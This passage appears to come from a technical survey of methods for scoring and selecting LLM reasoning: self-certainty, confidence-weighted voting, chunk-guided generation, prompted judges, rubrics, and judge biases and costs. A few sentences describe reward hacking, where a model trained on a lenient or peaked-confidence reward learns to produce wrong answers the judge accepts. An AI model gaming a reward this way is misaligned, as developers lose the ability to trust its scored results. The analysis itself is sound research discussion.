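A model's token probabilities might show which solutions to trust. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that the obvious score, the average log probability of the tokens the model wrote, favours long solutions and ones that never reach an answer, for example because the model keeps repeating itself.

Their alternative, self-certainty, uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at each position. It measures how far this distribution is from a uniform one, where every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p_j, the value at one position is

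C = −(1/V) × Σ ln(V × p_j)

The self-certainty of a solution is the average of C over all its positions. Here are three distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token probabilities | C |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 |

In the last row, multiplying each probability by four gives 3.4 and three values of 0.2. Their logarithms, 1.22 and three values of −1.61, sum to −3.60, so C is 0.90. C stays at 0.90 even if the model picks one of the unlikely tokens, whereas the log probability of that token would be −3.0.

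Self-certainty takes almost no extra computation because the model produces these distributions anyway. But the user needs access to them, and *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) points out that this limits the use of such methods with models available only through an API.

Choosing the single solution with the highest self-certainty did worse than majority voting. Kang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 64 solutions to each MATH problem. Taking the first solution with a readable answer got 49.1% right, taking the one with the highest self-certainty got 56.7%, and majority voting got 63.4%.

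They then combined the two methods in Borda voting, which ranks the N solutions by self-certainty and gives the solution at rank r a vote of weight (N − r + 1)^p. Suppose two of five solutions to Tim's problem end in $34 and rank first and second, while the other three end in $42. With p = 1, $34 gets 5 + 4 = 9 votes and $42 gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the minority answer wins. On MATH, Borda voting reached 64.1% with p = 1.2 but only 60.0% with p = 2. The gain over a plain vote was at most 0.7 points, and getting it requires tuning p on problems with known answers.

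### Why confident solutions can be wrong

A model's confidence is a better guide to which questions it tends to answer correctly than to which of its solutions to a question is correct. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested self-certainty with five models on three benchmarks in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026). When they compared two questions, the one the model answered correctly more often had the higher average self-certainty 73.3% of the time. When they compared a right and a wrong solution to the same question, which is the kind of comparison best-of-N depends on, the right one scored higher only 61.5% of the time, and chance is 50%. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the figure was 52.9%.

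These scores mostly measure fluency, which is part of the problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, shuffled the steps of solutions, or hid the earlier steps from the model while it scored the later ones. Choosing solutions by self-certainty, likelihood or entropy was usually about as accurate as before. If the scores depended on whether each step followed from the previous ones, these changes should have reduced accuracy much more.

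Using only the probability of the final answer doesn't solve this. For the Qwen model, Bahuguna measured how much more likely the chosen answer letter was than the next most likely one. Even in solutions that disagreed with the majority, the median ratio was more than 700 million to one. The reasoning had probably already determined the answer, so the model gave its letter a probability close to one whether or not it was correct.

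This is also a concern when self-certainty serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, because anything that makes the model's distributions more peaked raises the reward, including greater confidence in wrong answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies this use of self-certainty.

### Using confidence to improve a vote

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, sampled 512 solutions per problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens, and took a vote among those, weighted by confidence. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0% for a plain vote to 99.9%, but lowered it on HMMT 2025, another maths competition, from 92.9% to 88.9%. A smaller DeepSeek model gained 14.3 points on HMMT, so a user can't easily tell in advance whether the filter will help.

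A milder method keeps every vote but changes the weights. Zhou and colleagues ranked solutions by the model's certainty over the last 500 tokens, because certainty separates right from wrong solutions better near the end. This raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 79.7% with 256 samples per question, and four of the five models improved. They also used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many solutions each question needed, which cut generated tokens by 82% while average accuracy was 79.5%.

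Other reported gains over plain voting vary. *Believe Your Model* (2026) reports an average of about 77% on five benchmarks after filtering votes by the distribution of their confidence scores, compared with 73.3% for a plain vote. For agents that use websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* reports almost no benefit from the method of Fu and colleagues, which succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

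A small amount of training may improve the same model's estimates of whether an answer is correct. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a small set of trainable weights that reads the model's internal state, which contains more information than its token probabilities. The method needs only final-answer labels, and they report that it beat both confidence scores and separately trained verifiers on maths problems.

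### Steering a small model with a large one

Choosing among finished solutions can't help if they all contain mistakes. A scorer can instead choose among continuations while the model is still writing. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) did this with self-certainty, and in several tests the method matched or beat majority voting with a similar number of tokens.

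Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, use the probabilities of a second, larger model. Their method, chunk-level guided generation, repeats three steps:

1. The small model writes k possible continuations of the solution so far, each L tokens long (usually 20).
2. The large model reads each of these chunks and calculates the average log probability of its tokens.
3. The system adds the chunk with the best score to the solution and discards the others.

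It stops when the chosen chunk ends the solution. The large model never writes anything. In the contrastive version, the system also subtracts the small model's average log probability:

Score = average ln P_large(token) − average ln P_small(token)

Suppose Tim's solution has reached the discount and the small model proposes three chunks, shortened here, with invented log probabilities:

| Chunk | Large model | Small model | Contrastive score |
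|---|---|---|---|
| "The bundle costs $10 × 80% = $8" | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| "The two services cost $20 before the discount" | −0.55 | −0.90 | 0.35 |
| "Next, we need to find the cost of the bundle" | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.10 |

The large model's score alone would select the third chunk, a stock phrase that is likely under both models. The contrastive score selects the second chunk, which is much more likely under the large model than under the small one. This method relies on the models differing mainly where the large one is better at maths, and it doesn't check that the chunk is correct.

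### Is it as good as a trained PRM?

Chegini and Feizi compared their method with a search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger version of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM. In that search, the small model proposes whole reasoning steps and the PRM picks one. The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 32 candidates at a time. The large model that scores chunks in their method has 32 billion parameters, and the last column shows its accuracy when it answered the questions itself.

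| Benchmark | Problems | Majority voting | PRM-guided search | Contrastive chunks | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 79.7% | 92.3% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| MATH | 500 | 63.0% | 69.8% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 26.1% | 32.4% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| AMC23 | 40 | 34.2% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 52.5% |
| AIME24 | 30 | 4.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The two guided methods were almost level on GSM8K and MATH, and both did far better than voting. The contrastive method's 6.6-point lead on Minerva Math amounts to about 18 problems. That lead is fairly convincing because the method also led by 7.7 points with eight candidates and 8.5 with 16. The results on AMC23 and AIME24 are much weaker evidence because one problem is worth 2.5 points on AMC23 and 3.3 on AIME24, although the figures are averages over three runs.

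With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama scorer, the contrastive method led on four of the five benchmarks at 32 candidates, scoring 83.9% against 77.3% on GSM8K. The PRM comes from the Qwen family, so it may have been less suited to Llama's solutions.

Chegini and Feizi set the chunk length on each benchmark so that both scorers would intervene about equally often, but they didn't match the amount of computation. In the Qwen test, the PRM probably used more computation, because it is over twice the size of the 32-billion-parameter scorer and its solutions were longer. The 69.6% on MATH comes from chunks of 50 tokens, and the standard length of 20 gave 68.8%.

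The PRM did better when the small model was stronger. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16 candidates, PRM-guided search averaged 65.2% over the five benchmarks, against 63.7% for the contrastive method. Its lead was largest on GSM8K, where it scored 95.5% against 91.7%. The 72-billion-parameter model that scored the chunks for the contrastive method averaged 64.1% when it answered the questions itself, 0.4 points more than the small model it guided.

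Anyone who can run the large model as a scorer could therefore have it answer instead, and get similar or much better results. Guidance is worthwhile only if having the large model read many candidates takes less computation than having it write one solution. The same objection applies to the PRM, which also has 72 billion parameters and beat the large model's own answers by only 1.1 points.

### Why the same scores fail on finished solutions

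The large model's log probabilities work much less well for ranking complete solutions. On MATH, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, choosing the solution with the highest average log probability gave 55.8% accuracy with eight samples and 52.6% with 32. Accuracy with majority voting rose from 56.6% to 63.0% over the same range.

Chegini and Feizi attribute the worse result to timing, because by the end the small model has already made its mistakes and no scorer can undo them. This can't be the whole explanation. The share of problems with at least one right solution rose from 71.0% to 83.8%, so the scorer could have picked a right solution on more problems, yet it did worse.

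Averaging over a long text probably contributes. If a wrong number has a log probability 6 lower than the right one would have, it lowers the average by 0.3 in a 20-token chunk, which can easily change the choice. In a 300-token solution, it lowers the average by only 0.02, which small differences in wording can outweigh. A larger sample is also more likely to include a wrong solution that scores well because its prose is unusually predictable.

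Finished solutions also differ in length, as do natural reasoning steps. Chegini and Feizi found that the large model gave longer steps higher scores, even though the score is already an average per token. This is probably because the start of a step is harder to predict than the rest. If the first token has a log probability of −3 and every later one −0.2, a five-token step averages −0.76 and a 20-token step −0.34, so the longer step scores higher even if it is no better. Chunks of equal length avoid this bias but sometimes cut a step in the middle.

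### Step scores from training that has already happened

Step scores are especially hard to get for agents, which use tools and talk to users over many turns. An agent can't send an email or delete a file eight times to see how things turn out, so rollouts are often impossible. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, take the scores from the reinforcement learning that the agent's developer has already done. They compare the trained model with its reference model, the version from before that training:

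Progress advantage = β × ln [P_trained(action) / P_ref(action)]

This is the same ratio that the implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues uses, but here nobody trains a model for scoring. The formula follows from the way reinforcement learning usually works. The training rewards good outcomes and penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

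P_trained(action) = P_ref(action) × e^((Q − V)/β)

where Q is the value the model can expect after taking the action and V is the value of the situation before it. Dividing by P_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives Q − V, which is how much better the action is than the model's typical choice.

For example, a customer might ask an airline's agent to cancel a flight. If training raised the probability of checking the booking first from 0.3 to 0.6, that action scores ln 2 = 0.69 (with β = 1). If it lowered the probability of cancelling immediately from 0.4 to 0.1, that action scores ln 0.25 = −1.39. The system combines token scores into a score for each step, and then for the whole attempt.

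Oh and colleagues used these scores to choose among eight attempts at each task. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B. "Single attempt" means always taking the most likely token, and ThinkPRM-14B is a PRM trained on reasoning problems.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | ThinkPRM-14B | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4-MT (tool use) | 42.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 21.0% | 33.0% | 42.0% |
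| AgentDojo (general tasks) | 94.8% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| τ²-bench Airline (customer service) | 60.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% |
| Average | 54.6% | 54.9% | 62.1% |

With Gemma4-4B, a smaller Google model, progress advantage averaged 38.8% and ThinkPRM-14B averaged 33.6%. But for both models, all of the gain over a single attempt came from WebShop and Airline. On the other two benchmarks, generating and scoring eight attempts was no better than making one careful attempt.

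A prompted judge was often better than progress advantage at telling whether an attempt had succeeded. On customer-service tasks for a shop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on attempts by three of the four models tested. It ranked a successful attempt by Qwen3.5-9B above a failed one 90% of the time, compared with 68% for progress advantage. Oh and colleagues also picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which makes their results look somewhat better, although they report that a single fixed rule still beat the other methods.

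The biggest practical obstacle is finding the right reference model. Developers seldom publish the version of a model from just before reinforcement learning, so Oh and colleagues mostly had to use an earlier base model. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle game, and chose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. Progress advantage picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points with the base model. Mixing the weights of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference.

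## How accurately do prompted models judge reasoning without further training?

A strong reasoning model given only a prompt can judge mathematical solutions as well as most trained reward models, and often better. Ordinary chat models do much worse. Rubrics (written lists of criteria) can improve a judge, but so far they have helped little on maths, and they can't make up for weak reasoning.

### A prompt that stops at the first error

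Duan and colleagues published the prompt they used to label ActPRM's training data. It contains the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution. The judge must check the paragraphs in order, recalculating where necessary. If it finds an error, it must explain the error, suggest a correction and skip the remaining paragraphs, because they may depend on the faulty one. The last line of the reply is "Correct" or "Incorrect".

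In a good reply about Tim's cable bill, the model would analyze three steps. It would approve the first two, explain the misread discount in the third, and then give the verdict "Incorrect". The last step analyzed is the one with the error, so a program can turn the reply into the step labels 1, 1 and 0.

### Finding the first wrong step

The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench, from the comparison by Duan and colleagues and a more recent one in *GPRM* (2026).

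| Scorer | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted reasoning model | 87.1 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained PRM | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| ActPRM-X (7B) | Trained PRM | 82.7 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Prompted reasoning model | 81.7 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 70.0 |
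| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted chat model | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted chat model | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Prompted maths model | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

The best reasoning models had their largest advantage on hard problems. QwQ-32B matched the 72-billion-parameter PRM on grade-school questions but scored six points higher on Omni-MATH. This is probably because it can redo a calculation before giving a verdict, while the PRM has to score each step in a single pass.

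The chat models failed mainly by approving faulty solutions. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B recognised 94.1% of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 31.0% of the faulty ones. The figures for o1-mini were 95.6% and 80.2%, so almost all of its advantage came from locating errors.

Despite its skill at solving maths problems, the specialised maths model was a worse judge than the general model of the same size, possibly because its training concentrated on writing solutions. Training such models to score reasoning makes a large difference, since the PRM of the same family and size scored 78.3.

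These prompted judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's models are far better at maths and would probably score higher, but published comparisons don't yet include them. *GPRM*, from November 2026, still uses o1-mini and GPT-4o (61.9) as its proprietary judges. Trained scorers have also improved, and the verifier from Fan, Cong and colleagues reached 85.2.

The judges' lead almost disappears on PRMBench, where the errors are altered correct steps rather than mistakes models actually made. There o1-mini scored 68.8, the 72-billion-parameter PRM 68.2 and ActPRM-X 66.7. The large PRM was slightly ahead of o1-mini in two of the three categories but ten points behind in the third, which covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Labels that only mark steps as right or wrong do little to train a PRM to penalize redundant steps.

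### Outside mathematics

A prompted judge needs no new training data when the subject changes. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Three people looked for the first error in each solution, and the dataset includes only solutions on which at least two agreed.

PRMs and prompted models were both much weaker here than on maths. The PRMs' skill generally did not transfer, while the prompted models kept some ability to find errors. Prompted models more often flagged errors that weren't there, while PRMs more often missed real ones.

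The types of error may explain part of this. In all five logic categories, more than 80% of the mistakes were conclusions that didn't follow from the available information, and few or none were miscalculations. All but two of the PRMs had been trained only on maths. Some of them give each step a number, so they also needed labelled examples from the new subject before testing. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used 40 solutions per category to find the best cutoff between right and wrong.

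### Choosing the right answer

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one when both come from the same model. Liu and colleagues at Skywork used it to compare their reward models with prompted judges.

| Scorer | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 78.8% |
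| o3-mini (low effort) | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 74.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Skywork 8B (Llama) | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Skywork 8B (Llama), experimental | 79.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 83.4% |

The reward models were better on knowledge, and o3-mini with high effort was better on reasoning and coding. Skywork's lead in maths, 89.3% to 87.5%, is too small to mean anything, because it is a difference of one pair out of the benchmark's 56 maths pairs.

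The average also depends heavily on how the subjects are weighted. Liu and colleagues weight them equally, although coding has 42 pairs and knowledge has 154. If every pair counts equally, o3-mini with high effort got 283 of the 350 pairs right (80.9%), the standard Skywork model 275 (78.6%) and the experimental one 286 (81.7%). The best prompted judge and the best reward model are then practically level, only three pairs apart.

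The scoring rules make the test harder for prompted judges. A judge must choose correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so independent random guesses would succeed only 25% of the time. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order can't affect its choice, and random scores would be right 50% of the time.

More thinking helped o3-mini as a judge mainly when it had to work something out. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised its reasoning score by 20.4 points but its knowledge score by only 4.5, since a judge that doesn't know a fact usually can't deduce it.

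### Judges from 2026

Newer models have mostly appeared in other tests. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average.

However, each judge received the correct answer, so the task was closer to comparing two answers than to checking an argument. The judges' own verdicts also supplied most of the labels used to score them. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort level agreed on an item, their verdict became its label, which happened for 553 of the 600 items. Because 429 of those verdicts were unanimous, average accuracy couldn't have been lower than about 90%.

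*RankJudge* (2026) compared judges on artificial multi-turn conversations and rated them on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a single number. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 and GPT-5.5 second with 1,867, a gap that means Gemini would win about 63% of direct comparisons between the two. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1,510, below Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company, so a model's general reputation is an unreliable guide to how well it judges. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the test material, so the ranking also depends on its standards.

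### A rubric from 70 preference pairs

A plain prompt gives the judge no criteria for a good answer. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025), Xie, Huang and colleagues from Alibaba and Ant Group developed a way to find criteria from a few preference pairs without changing any model's weights. They used Qwen3-32B to write the criteria.

The method first looks at one pair at a time:

1. The model reads both answers and the label, and writes criteria that explain why the preferred answer is better.
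2. A judge applies the criteria to the pair.
3. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times.

This produces many overlapping criteria, so the second stage selects a short list. The system converts each criterion into an embedding and measures how much variety a list of n criteria contains:

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E is a matrix with one embedding per column, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant and ε is a constant, set to 0.5. C is higher when the embeddings point in different directions. If each embedding has length 1, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion, whose embedding is at right angles to the first, raises it to 1.10. If the system then adds a copy of either one, C falls to 1.07. At each step, the system picks the criterion that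 raises C most, and it stops when the increase is very small.

The system processes pairs in batches of ten and stops after two batches in a row add almost nothing new. With pairs from HelpSteer3, it stopped after seven batches, or 70 pairs. It grouped the roughly 60 remaining criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements and clear structure. None of the criteria was specific to maths.

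Xie, Huang and colleagues call the cost of building the rubric minimal but give no figure. A rough upper limit is 1,400 model calls, from 70 pairs with ten attempts each and two calls per attempt. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per call and $1 per million tokens, those calls would cost about $2.80. The 70 labels could easily cost more.

### Does the rubric beat a trained reward model?

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested the rubric with Qwen3-8B as the judge and compared it with Skywork's reward model built on the same base.

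| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 74.4% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, five example pairs in the prompt | 72.6% | 86.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt adapted from Arena-Hard | 78.9% | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 70-pair rubric | 80.9% | 88.3% | 75.7% |
| Skywork reward model (Qwen3-8B) | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

The main result is a score of 80.91% on RewardBench 2 using 70 preference pairs, compared with 78.20% for a model trained on 26 million pairs. But a prompt adapted from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, scored nearly as high on RewardBench 2 and higher on JudgeBench without using any preference pairs. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the same prompt scored lower than the plain prompt on JudgeBench, so a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

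The RewardBench 2 comparison also appears to mix two kinds of average. Skywork's 78.2% is the benchmark's official score, a plain average over six domains. Xie, Huang and colleagues give domain scores only for the 32-billion-parameter judge, and these match its overall score only if domains with more prompts count for more (they range from 102 to 495 prompts). With that weighting, the Skywork model would score about 84%, above the rubric's 80.9%. (The two papers may score the "Ties" domain differently, but it has only 5% of the prompts.) With a plain average, the 32-billion-parameter judge with the rubric scores 79.4%, while Skywork's Llama-based reward model scores 84.1% with a quarter of the parameters.

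The result therefore shows that an untrained 8-billion-parameter model can come close, at least when it thinks before answering and votes ten times per verdict, as it did here, but not that 70 pairs can replace 26 million.

The prompted judge beats Skywork's trained reward models on maths, with or without the rubric. Qwen3-32B got 85.8% of the maths prompts in RewardBench 2 right with a plain prompt and 86.3% with the rubric, a difference of one prompt out of 183. Skywork's two standard 8-billion-parameter models scored 77.0% and 77.6%, and the experimental one scored 83.1%. The rubric's largest gain was 25.5 points on "Ties", where the judge has to recognise several equally good answers.

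How much the rubric helps also depends on the judge's ability. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, it raised the RewardBench 2 score only from 43.8% to 45.4%. Skywork trained a Llama model of the same version and size into a reward model that scored 84.1%. Differences in how the averages were calculated can't explain a gap that large. Training helps a weak base model far more than one that already reasons well.

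### Rubrics written for each question

A rubric written for a specific question can mention details that a fixed list of criteria can't, such as the discount in Tim's bill, but a bad rubric can mislead the judge. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) measured this on 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench, using a Qwen3-8B judge trained on 5,000 preference pairs. The judge's accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric and 62.4% with a random one written by the base model. Rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised accuracy to 74.7%, and those it rated poorly lowered it to 49.3%. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one, so a user without preference labels couldn't select good rubrics this way.

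Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained both the rubric writer and the judge. For each pair, the base model wrote 16 rubrics, and they kept the one that moved the judge furthest towards the right answer and the one that moved it furthest towards the wrong answer. The rubric writer learned to produce the helpful kind, and the judge learned to tell the two kinds apart so that it could ignore misleading rubrics. This raised the score on RM-Bench from 80.1% for untrained Qwen3-8B to 87.8%, but the score on JudgeBench rose only from 60.9% to 63.5%. When an untrained Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics for a Qwen3-8B judge with ordinary training, the average over four benchmarks was 78.4%, compared with 78.5% for the specially trained models, so a larger untrained rubric writer can apparently help as much as the special training.

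Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) also trained both a rubric writer and a judge in *CDRRM*, but they tested the rubric writer with an untrained judge too. A large model compared the two answers in each pair, quoting the passages that supported its analysis, and then wrote a short rubric. Qwen3-8B learned to write rubrics from 3,000 of these examples. Using its rubrics, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge scored 86.1% on RM-Bench. Training the judge as well gave 85.8%, though it improved scores on two other benchmarks.

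These gains are hard to compare across papers. Untrained Qwen3-8B without a rubric scored 80.1% on RM-Bench in Kawabata and Sugawara's tests and 86.9% in those of Xie, Huang and colleagues. The second score is higher than the rubric-assisted score of 86.1%, so the prompt and settings can evidently matter as much as the rubric.

### Rubrics built from mistakes

General criteria such as clarity are a poor guide to whether a proof or calculation is right. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) built lists of reasoning errors instead. A language model compared failed solutions with the correct answers and described what had gone wrong. Each entry has a short description, a keyword and instructions for recognising the error. For example, an entry with the keyword "discount" might describe applying a discount to one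 item when it covers several.

The lists had about 250 entries per subject, too many to check every time, so the judge first chose the keywords that fit a new solution, then checked only the entries under those keywords. It marked the solution wrong if any entry applied. This method caught more faulty solutions than a plain prompt and raised overall accuracy by up to 11.6%, but it also rejected correct solutions more often.

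Weir, Sanders and colleagues then used the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, with Amazon's Nova Lite as the judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model initially scored 5.5% on difficult maths problems. Training with a plain judge raised its score to 10.5%, with the rubric judge to 15.2%, and with an answer key to 16.1%. Building the rubric took 200 failed solutions with known answers, while the key required 1,400 answers. The rubric judge's lead over the plain judge amounts to about 16 of the 340 test problems, and each trained score comes from the best point in training. The result is promising for subjects where answers are expensive to obtain, but it needs to be confirmed on a larger test.

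### Answer order and style

Judges that compare two answers may favor one because of its position. Qwen3-8B scored 73.1% on JudgeBench in tests by Xie, Huang and colleagues, but 60.9% in tests by Kawabata and Sugawara, who required the right choice in both orders. The prompts and the number of votes also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to answer order. An older 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu3-8B-SFT, scored 22.7% under the stricter rule, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

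The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. This doubles the cost, and if the two verdicts disagree, the user still doesn't know which answer is better. Scoring each answer separately avoids the bias, but the judge can't compare the two solutions to find where they diverge.

Style can also sway a judge. RM-Bench tests this with pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished than the right one. On these hard pairs, Qwen3-32B with a plain prompt chose correctly 77.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% on the whole benchmark. Its accuracy on hard pairs fell to 37.0% for everyday chat questions, so it usually chose the polished wrong answer. On hard maths pairs it was 85.4%, probably because the judge can check a calculation regardless of how it looks.

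The 70-pair rubric raised these two figures to 50.9% and 90.0%. The improvement for chat is real, but 50.9% is still only chance level.

Style also affects trained reward models. The accuracy of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, fell from 92.1% on easy pairs to 54.0% on hard ones. Skywork's curated data reduced the drop considerably, with its Llama-based 8-billion-parameter model falling from 97.0% to 86.5%.

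### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Earlier research found that language models tend to favour their own output. This bias matters more when a judge compares different models or supplies the reward for training than in best-of-N, where all the candidates usually come from the same model.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) found no preference among judges for models from their own family. Three judges scored each model's work on 1,000 tasks that required external tools. Claude Opus 4.7 came second when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, third under GPT-5.4 and fifth under Claude Opus 4.6, the judge from its own family. This is one model on one kind of task, so it doesn't rule out the bias elsewhere.

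A panel of judge models from different companies is a common remedy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 experiment in which a panel of smaller models matched human judgments more closely than a single large model did, showed less self-preference and cost less. But a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make, such as misreading the word "each".

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that evaluation is circular when a model is trained on one judge's rewards and then tested by a judge from the same family. A model that has learned to exploit the first judge's blind spots will probably also score well with the second. An independent answer key or human check avoids this, where one is available.

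### Strict judges, lenient judges and missing verdicts

Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes, one accepting wrong answers and the other rejecting correct ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Switching between models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9, while accuracy barely changed. A lenient judge is likely to be more dangerous for reinforcement learning, since a model can learn to produce the wrong answers the judge accepts. A developer can measure leniency on a small labelled sample, but has to measure it again after changing the judge's model or prompt.

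A judge's explanation may not match its score. In preliminary tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave scores inconsistent with its written reasoning. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't have this problem, and the researchers used Opus 4.5 instead.

A judge model run by another company can also stop working partway through an evaluation. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four models were supposed to judge 8,750 attempts at fixing software, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653, so the main analysis used only three judges. A reward model on the user's own computers can fail too, but the user can restart it and be sure that its weights haven't changed.

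### Problems the judge can't solve

The judge's own ability is the hardest limit to work around. JudgeBench includes only questions that GPT-4o sometimes answered correctly. Yet when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to them, it chose the correct one in both presentation orders only 54.1% of the time on reasoning questions and 50.6% on knowledge questions.

A prompted judge may rely on surface signs. Weir, Sanders and colleagues noticed that their plain judge was very likely to approve a solution that seemed to have reached a final answer, whether or not the answer was sound. One of their alternative prompts therefore hid the last quarter of the solution to make the judge look at the reasoning.

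Supplying the correct answer helps far more, because the judge then has much less to work out. This is how the judges tested by Vaugrante and Hagendorff marked answers to extremely hard questions so accurately. Reducing their reasoning effort did not change their accuracy, whereas reducing o3-mini's on JudgeBench, which supplies no correct answer, lowered accuracy by more than 11 points.

A user with a new problem has no answer key, so that remedy isn't available. The user can choose a stronger judge, but a model strong enough to judge the solutions reliably may also be able to solve the problem itself.

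## How much computation does each verdict take?

A verdict on one solution can take from tens of millions to about a quadrillion arithmetic operations. Most of the difference comes from the scoring model's size and whether it writes an analysis. Training a model to score doesn't change the computation per token, although a trained verifier may need fewer critiques to reach the same accuracy. In one direct comparison, a small reward model added 2% to the computation used to sample the solutions, while one written critique per solution added 155%.

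### Reading is quick and writing is slow

A language model does about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use this rule to compare the costs of solving and checking:

FLOPs = 2 × parameters × tokens

Reading a 625-token solution (the average length in Duan and colleagues' data) with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 7 billion × 625, or 8.8 trillion FLOPs. A 32-billion-parameter judge takes 40 trillion to read it and another 123 trillion to write a 1,920-token critique. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones. The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so the rule underestimates the total for very long critiques.

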